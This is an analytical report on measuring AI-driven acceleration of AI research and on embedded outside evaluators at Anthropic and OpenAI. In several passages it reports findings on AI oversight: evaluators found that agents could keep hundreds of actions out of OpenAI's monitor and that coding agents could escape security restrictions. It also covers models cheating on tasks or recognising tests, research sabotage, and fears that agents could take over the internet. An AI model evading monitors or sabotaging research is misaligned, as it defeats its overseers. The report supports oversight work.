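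A measure can track how capable models are, how quickly they improve, or how much of the research AI does. A company could hand most of its research to AI and still progress slowly if the AI worked on unimportant problems. It could also speed up for reasons unrelated to automation, such as buying more chips.

### Fourteen metrics and the data they need

Chan, Padarath and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gave the broadest list of measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). They argued that the usual evidence, scores on capability benchmarks, reveals little about what happens inside a company. A model that writes code well in a test may save researchers less time when they have to fit the code into a large existing system. Benchmarks also mostly cover software engineering rather than tasks such as choosing which idea to test.

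Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, in four groups, to track the extent of automation and the speed of AI progress, including whether safety research keeps up with capabilities research. The metrics are also meant to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

| Group | What the metrics track | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; the same performance compared with people and mixed teams; how much deliberate sabotage oversight catches; misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computing power needed for a given score | Test results, skilled human participants, a sealed copy of the company's research systems, training records |
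| Surveys | Productivity gains that staff report; the use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Regular questionnaires, plus one each time such a decision is made |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI to subvert real research | Time-tracking software, labelled records of code and analyses, systems that detect incidents |
| Organisation | Number, seniority and performance of researchers; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions AI may take with or without approval | Personnel records, logs of chip use, accounts, lists of permissions |

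Some of these measures are simple to calculate. If a company needs half as much computing power this year as last year to reach the same benchmark score, its efficiency has doubled. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers has a "capital share" of 75 percent. If it doubles its computing budget and spends the same on researchers, the share rises to 86 percent. Automation could explain that rise, but so could a larger training run with no added automation.

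The defects metric comes closest to measuring the oversight gap directly. In an invented case, 6 percent of AI-written changes to a program contain a serious fault when nobody reviews them, and 2 percent do when a person reviews them, so review removes about two thirds of the faults. If the reviewed figure later rises to 4 percent while the unreviewed figure stays at 6, reviewers are falling behind. The comparison works only if the two sets of changes are similar, but companies may well send the riskiest code to a reviewer.

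Chan and colleagues advised using the metrics together, since each has weaknesses that another can offset. For example, an experiment in which a model follows instructions to sabotage research shows whether oversight would catch the sabotage, but not whether a model would try it on its own. A count of real incidents helps show whether models do try it, but misses any incidents that nobody noticed.

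The main obstacle is that companies hold almost all the data. Early in 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described public evidence on automated research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases". Chan and colleagues suggested that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry-wide totals. That would protect secrets, but the totals could not show which company had broken an agreement to slow down. Their paper is a plan for collecting data and sets no threshold at which anyone should act.

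### Anthropic's evidence from inside

In June 2026, Anthropic made a similar case for internal evidence in *When AI builds itself*. It cited CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reported that models reproduced about 20 percent of the results in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later. It argued that such tests show what models can do but not how much they speed up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside the companies.

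Anthropic's most quoted figure was that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. But the amount of code is a poor measure of development speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had become the constraint as Claude produced more. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, under which the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the parts that stay slow.

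Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when only part of a process gets faster. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, the whole process speeds up by 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would be only twice as fast.

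In September 2026 Anthropic moved from counting code to rating how much of the work Claude was responsible for. Its R&D Automation Index sorts research and development work by level of automation. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. According to Anthropic's post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August.

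The meaning of the 26 percent figure depends on the unit of work. If Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and each of those would take a person 2 hours while each of the other 74 would take 20, Claude leads 26 percent of the tasks but only 3 percent of the work by time. A sample that includes many small tasks would therefore show much more automation than one weighted by hours or importance. The index could also rise just because AI makes small tasks so easy that staff request more of them.

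Another weakness is that Anthropic disclosed using its own models to rate the work, and they might overstate how much a model did. However, a constant bias can't easily explain the rise. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with 10 percent of the work that people led, the February figure could not have been under 1 percent. Rating errors would have had to become much more common between February and August, perhaps because a newer model did the rating or the work became harder to classify. People could test for this by rating a random sample of tasks from both months without knowing which month each task came from.

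The index also gives little basis for a forecast, because two public endpoints are too few to show which curve the share is following. If it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 51 percent in February 2027, but an S-shaped curve through the same two points, taking the first as exactly 1 percent, would put it at about 92 percent. Benjamin Todd, a commentator quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to near-full automation by the end of that year. The last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

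### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR asked more directly whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and, if so, whether AI was the reason. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic gave the assessors far more data than outsiders normally see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. The assessors also interviewed about 15 key staff, though not on the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

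The main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects uncertainty about the trend in the scores, which may not track capability perfectly. METR therefore also gave a broader judgement that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

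Including unreleased models raised METR's speed-up figure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR's data included three internal models that had finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in its Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer models. Anyone who relied on published models would have learned of the change later and seen a smaller one. thezvi noted that someone looking only at published models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Mythos, and had otherwise kept to the old rate.

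### How much of it is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae. If the company is working at twice its old rate, this estimate implies that it would be working at roughly 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

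The evidence for this attribution is weaker than the evidence for the estimated rate. METR could measure the rate from scores, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in the same months without Claude. Ruling out compute leaves other possible causes, such as better researchers or a few lucky discoveries.

Staff reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls in October, employees who used the most capable internal model said that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. Under Amdahl's law, both figures could be roughly right. If half of the work becomes 12 times faster and the other half does not change, the work as a whole becomes 1.85 times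 faster.

METR (2026) had already found in May, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk. Its objections included the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The November findings fit that warning, since staff told METR that AI had sped up research mainly by assisting people and much less by working fully autonomously.

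That also helps interpret Anthropic's index. Claude could lead a quarter of the company's work and still contribute most of its value by helping people with the rest. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

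The 1.9 figure may be too high. AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, where models may improve faster than on messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the index has sometimes understated gains in practical use, and some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

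### What METR could not publish

The terms of access let Anthropic redact anything not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say when they depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. This argument is serious, because if METR had described a training method that doubles the pace of research, publishing it could have caused the acceleration METR was worried about. But the risk of publishing the evidence doesn't mean that nobody else should see it. thezvi endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic,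 which could give lawmakers the full report without giving it to competitors.

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR was evidently willing to contradict its host, since it found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" how much acceleration was taking place.

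### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI published Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposed that companies compare their base models by perplexity, a measure many AI researchers already use. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet trained to hold conversations or reason at length.

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Perplexity measures how well it predicted the tokens that actually came. For N tokens, it is

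exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p ),

where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. The part inside the brackets is the average negative log-likelihood per token, also called the cross-entropy loss, so perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30. Their average is 1.46, and the perplexity is about 4.3. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.39, and a loss of 1.9 to 6.69. Any fall of 0.1 in the loss reduces perplexity by about 9.5 percent.

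Pachocki reported the loss on OpenAI's internal codebase, calling it log-perplexity. The perplexities below assume he used natural logarithms. They are low because code is much more repetitive than ordinary prose.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of chain of thought |
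| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later model tested on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | A series of "groundbreaking" results |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki argued that new abilities mostly come from better prediction, and that perplexity remains informative when benchmarks become too easy. Perplexity would also measure progress whether people or AI did the research. He feared that AI could produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as early as 2027, too quickly for safety research to keep up.

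The main advantage of perplexity is that developers can calculate it during pretraining, so a company that had accepted a limit could stop before it finished the model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quoted a METR employee who, speaking personally, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing but preferred it to a cap on computing power alone. Such a cap would not account for more efficient methods, which let a company build a stronger model with the same chips.

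OpenAI's own figures show a steep improvement in 2026. Pachocki attributed most of it to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different companies and Pachocki was discussing only pretraining.

### Why perplexity scores are hard to compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently, so two models that predict a text equally well can have different average losses per token. For example, two models might each predict a 1,000-character passage with a total negative log-likelihood of 400. If the first company's tokeniser (the program that divides the text) produces 250 tokens, its model's loss is 1.6 and its perplexity 4.95. If the second company's tokeniser produces 200, its model's loss is 2.0 and its perplexity 7.39, which makes the second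 model look much worse.

Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this problem, since both models would score 0.4 per character. The same problem may affect even OpenAI's own series. The company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi noted a concern that the published graph might not correct for this.

The choice of text causes a deeper problem. A model predicts text better when it has trained on similar material, so a company that trains heavily on code will do well on a test made of code. OpenAI acknowledged that predicting code was not a sensible test of the older GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they had trained on. A shared test could help, but if companies knew its contents, they could train on it and improve their scores without building better models. Keeping the text secret would prevent that, though someone trustworthy would have to hold it.

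In one comparison between companies, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supported OpenAI's effort but cautioned that companies' scores were not directly comparable. Even with the same text, OpenAI's models might have an advantage from training on code in a similar style.

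### What perplexity leaves out

Much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, and perplexity does not capture these gains. Pachocki conceded that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

OpenAI's graph shows the size of the omission. thezvi pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. An industry limit set just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of the progress in reasoning between them. The limit would also give companies a strong incentive to put their effort into later training, so relying on the measure would make it less useful.

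It is also hard to say where to set a limit. Pachocki admitted that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, either, though it can't reach zero because some of what people write is unpredictable. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, a drop from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, while a drop from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Equal drops in loss could therefore have very different consequences.

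The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph came from the company's method of measurement. Thezvi doubted this but noted that OpenAI had tested its models on only a small amount of text kept out of training. Outsiders can't determine whether Ord is right without access to the models and the private code.

### How the four efforts compare

| Requirement | Chan and colleagues' metrics | Anthropic's index | METR's assessment | OpenAI's perplexity scores |
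|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable | Possible if companies agree on definitions | No; it rates one company's work | Not yet; it uses Anthropic's own capability index | Partly, if companies use the same text and correct for tokenisers |
| Timely | Varies by metric | Fairly; August's figure appeared in September | Slow; one estimate took 11 weeks | Yes; available during pretraining |
| Hard to game | Better in combination | No; the company's models rate the work | Fairly, but only for easily checked tasks | No; companies can shift effort to later training |
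| Open to outside checking | Recommended, but mostly not yet arranged | Very limited | Yes for METR, mostly not for the public | Limited by private data and models |
| Has a threshold | No | None known | Bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework | Proposed, without a number |

METR's assessment is the most credible of the four because outsiders examined the evidence. It is also the least suited to stopping a training run, because the run could finish before a similar review did. Perplexity is less credible but better suited to that purpose, because it can be measured during training. An evaluator could combine the two by measuring perplexity on a secret text during training and also assessing the effects of later training, but companies would have to give it continuous access.

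### Did the staff letter produce these measures?

Most of this work began before the letter, so the letter cannot be its original cause. Chan and colleagues published their metrics four months earlier. Anthropic had already called, in its June essay, for evidence from inside companies and for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development. The many Anthropic employees who signed the letter were asking for something their employer had publicly supported for almost two months.

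METR's assessment began after the letter, but McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had started the process leading to it earlier in the year because the company expected faster progress. He also said this work was separate from Anthropic's commitment to pacing. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey in May supports his account that the work was already under way.

The index is a less clear case. Anthropic published it seven weeks after the letter and a few days after Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower development, so either could have encouraged the company to release it. But the index also continues the argument of the June essay, which is enough to explain why the company published it.

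OpenAI's proposal is the most plausible effect of the call for pacing. Pachocki offered his figures as a step towards "a shared scientific basis for future pacing efforts" and accepted that they would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. He had signed the July letter and then written in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He had also called for slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

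Still, he did not cite the letter in his November proposal. He had signed the request and had the authority to answer part of it, so his own worries may explain both his signature and the publication. Sam Altman suggested another reason, that discussing perplexity could help the companies meet their promise to develop standards under the White House accord. The letter may have helped spread the idea of pacing, but there is no direct evidence that OpenAI would have kept the figures secret without it.

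### Does any measure yet trigger a decision?

Anthropic comes closest to having a numerical trigger. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the reason. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

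Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion is reasonable, but METR's figures don't establish it, because the estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two and has a wide interval on both sides. Anthropic's test also refers to the fastest earlier rate, and that rate may be higher than METR's baseline. If it was 20 percent higher, the speed-up would be about 1.6, short of the threshold.

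The policy leaves Anthropic to resolve doubts about its own progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood under the policy.

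No company is known to have paused because one of these measures crossed a threshold. METR's report probably did not prompt Anthropic's November delay to pretraining, which the company had already disclosed to investors. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop when it can't adequately safeguard its systems, and it said it was acting on that promise when it paused training in the summer, but it paused in response to the Hugging Face break-in, not a measure.

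In theory, Pachocki's proposal would change this. He wanted companies to agree not to cross a first limit until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then set the next limit. PYMNTS noted that he named neither a first limit nor a date. thezvi reported that OpenAI already had an internal model with a better score than GPT-6.2, so companies may have little time to agree on a limit before one of them reaches the 0.68 to 0.70 range, where Pachocki expects new and unknown abilities.

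## Did staff pressure bring outside evaluators into the companies?

METR could challenge Anthropic's account of its own acceleration only because Anthropic had shown it unreleased models and internal figures. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to make such access routine through embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic has since kept much more of that promise than OpenAI has. Staff helped raise the subject, but the Hugging Face incident and earlier trials with METR explain the promises better than any employee's public statement does.

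### What an evaluator can see from inside

Most outside testing starts with a nearly finished model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has, since GPT-4, given independent teams early versions of its models to test with their own methods before release. The teams learn how a model behaves in those tests, but usually much less about how it came to behave that way.

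Suppose a company finds that a coding model cheats on 20 percent of impossible tasks. It trains the model on similar tasks until the figure falls to 1 percent, then sends the model to an outside tester, who also finds 1 percent. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise this kind of task. An embedded evaluator could test the earlier versions, read the training data, ask the engineers why they chose those tasks, and check whether the model still cheats in the company's daily work.

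In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that embedded evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. He compared them with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out that line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

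Conversations with staff matter as much to evaluators as documents do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer may tell an evaluator about a problem she would not have thought to look for in the files.

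### What independence requires

An outside evaluator's access does little for the public if the company controls what the evaluator says. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Some redaction is reasonable because companies have real secrets to protect, but readers need to know that something is missing and whether the evaluator's conclusion depends on it.

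Companies also worry that evaluators will pass secrets to competitors or lose them to hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to publicly available models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

METR can turn down a bad arrangement without losing income, because it takes no payment for its evaluations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it could still lose access, and the wish to be invited back gives an evaluator a reason to be gentle. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the August report on the Hugging Face incident, argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse future access. That goes too far, since METR and its partner Redwood Research have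 published unflattering findings about OpenAI.

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Even a nonprofit that meets it can become an embedded evaluator only if the company chooses it.

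### Trials before the promise

METR once wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its work with AI companies was informal and that it did not yet have formal access arrangements. One of its staff later spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

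OpenAI ran its own trial from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that stayed on the premises.

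The two researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, on 22 October. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that they could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

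This trial started a week before employees published their letter on pacing, and the three organisations must have arranged it earlier. Both companies were therefore already admitting evaluators for short, narrow exercises when staff made their request.

### Two promises in September

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, without waiting for competitors. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent. Evaluator access was the first step of a three-step plan. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law or other rules stood in the way. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei put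 evaluators first because companies could use them to verify each other's promises to slow down.

Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Neither man defined "employee-like" precisely. Employees can usually read internal messages, approach colleagues without permission and stay for years. They also have to follow a manager's instructions and keep the company's secrets, which an independent evaluator cannot always do. The negotiations that followed were largely about this difference. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

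### The terms the companies agreed

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

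OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the main terms, as the companies and evaluators announced them.

| Term | OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI and METR, November | OpenAI and Apollo, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and staff | Three weeks, two researchers | Ongoing, six staff | A first phase; staff numbers not announced | Four months, six staff |
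| Subject | Monitoring of internal agents | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Main limits | Supervised visits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | One training run; no internal Slack | Selected models and records; pre-approved staff; no internal Slack |
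| Publication | Broad summary only | Anthropic has no veto | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | Two reports, after redaction |
| Can the evaluator discuss redactions? | Not independently | Yes, and dispute them publicly | Not announced | Yes, including how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the broadest of these, but METR is the only evaluator in the top of the three access tiers the company is creating. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR does but can publish without approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish.

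The exclusion of model architecture could matter a great deal because, as the dispute over Astra showed, a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning anyone can read. If Anthropic adopted a design like Astra's, METR might observe that Anthropic's models had become harder to monitor without being able to find out why.

### How OpenAI narrowed its promise

OpenAI's November agreements let outsiders study important questions, including some about unreleased models, but they are narrow. thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. The METR assessment also covers less than METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. A second, broader METR assessment depends on further agreement.

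Transluce's first assignment lasts only six weeks, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to inspection.

Apollo's rules on talking to OpenAI employees are particularly restrictive. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An engineer who thinks managers are ignoring a danger would probably not approach Apollo under this rule. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This reduces the risk of publishing a mistaken rumour. It also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm an embarrassing fact, although Apollo may then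 report the refusal.

Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's contact with METR until the company dismissed him, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed at the same time, wrote that he had seen evaluators bargaining for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. Both men are in a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their accounts.

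OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Short pilots might be a sensible start, especially for a company worried about leaks, but Altman had promised employee-like access, and OpenAI has not announced when it will provide it.

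### What the evaluators can and cannot change

Anthropic's arrangement reaches the fourth rung of the ladder of effects, a measure checked by outsiders, for at least some questions. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August risk report and published its own conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised METR's position in October as doubting the methods but agreeing that the risk was low. METR's separate report on acceleration is a poor test of the October terms, because METR had started it two months before Anthropic announced them.

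Anthropic has about 930 staff for each of the six embedded METR employees, going by July's LinkedIn count, so the six can check only part of what the company does. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six would spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, because a small team can find serious problems in the areas it examines without being able to vouch for the rest.

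None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) wrote that testers had told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. This slightly overstates Apollo's conclusion, which was that its own tests were not substantial evidence either way. Under these terms, an embedded evaluator who reached Apollo's conclusion would have no more power over the release than Apollo had.

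### The steps in Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His outline for a federal law also included risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and broader measures to pace development. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that compliance should not shield companies from liability, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

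Amodei also described steps that Anthropic had taken alone. It delayed pretraining its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that he compared this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it gives people time to study a model before using it to help build the next one.

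Fourteen days is a modest limit. If a company finished a new frontier model every 12 weeks, the rule would keep the newest model out of capabilities research for a sixth of the time, and researchers could use the previous model during those two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would take up most or all of the 12 weeks.

Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt as safety research. The blog also noted that Anthropic had kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November. METR's embedded staff are well placed to check whether Anthropic follows the 14-day rule, but they do not appear to have reported on it yet.

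Some critics think the plan gives too much power to government. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expected such rules to protect established companies from competitors. Embedded evaluators resolve neither objection, because they watch the companies rather than the regulator, and a small developer might struggle to accommodate them.

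### What moved Amodei and Altman?

Amodei gave two reasons for the September essay. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI was helping to build it. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which he thought every frontier AI company should treat as its own. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

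Neither reason was a statement by staff, but staff did influence how he presented his plan. He adopted Jasmine Wang's term "pacing" and linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the website of the July letter, which he had signed. The link shows that he took up the signers' cause, but they had not named embedded evaluators among the tools they wanted.

Amodei's support for outside scrutiny also came before the letter. In June, he wrote in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models. By September, he only had to extend his support from testers outside the company to evaluators inside it, an arrangement METR had already tried at Anthropic.

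Jacob Coxon resigned four days before the September essay. Amodei probably needed longer than that to prepare a three-step plan and commit his company to part of it, though the resignation may have affected when he published. Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Coxon had brought safety concerns into the mainstream and so helped make people more receptive to the essay.

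Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It had confidentially filed a draft prospectus before the essay appeared, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A reputation for care could appeal to investors, but using embedded evaluators to build one is risky because they may report unfavourable findings. On 5 November, two weeks before the shares began trading, METR reported that Anthropic had understated how much its work was accelerating.

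Government pressure may also have contributed. Tom's Guide reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating AI companies. Axios had reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Both companies might therefore have wanted to show in September that they could supervise themselves, though neither is known to have given this as a reason.

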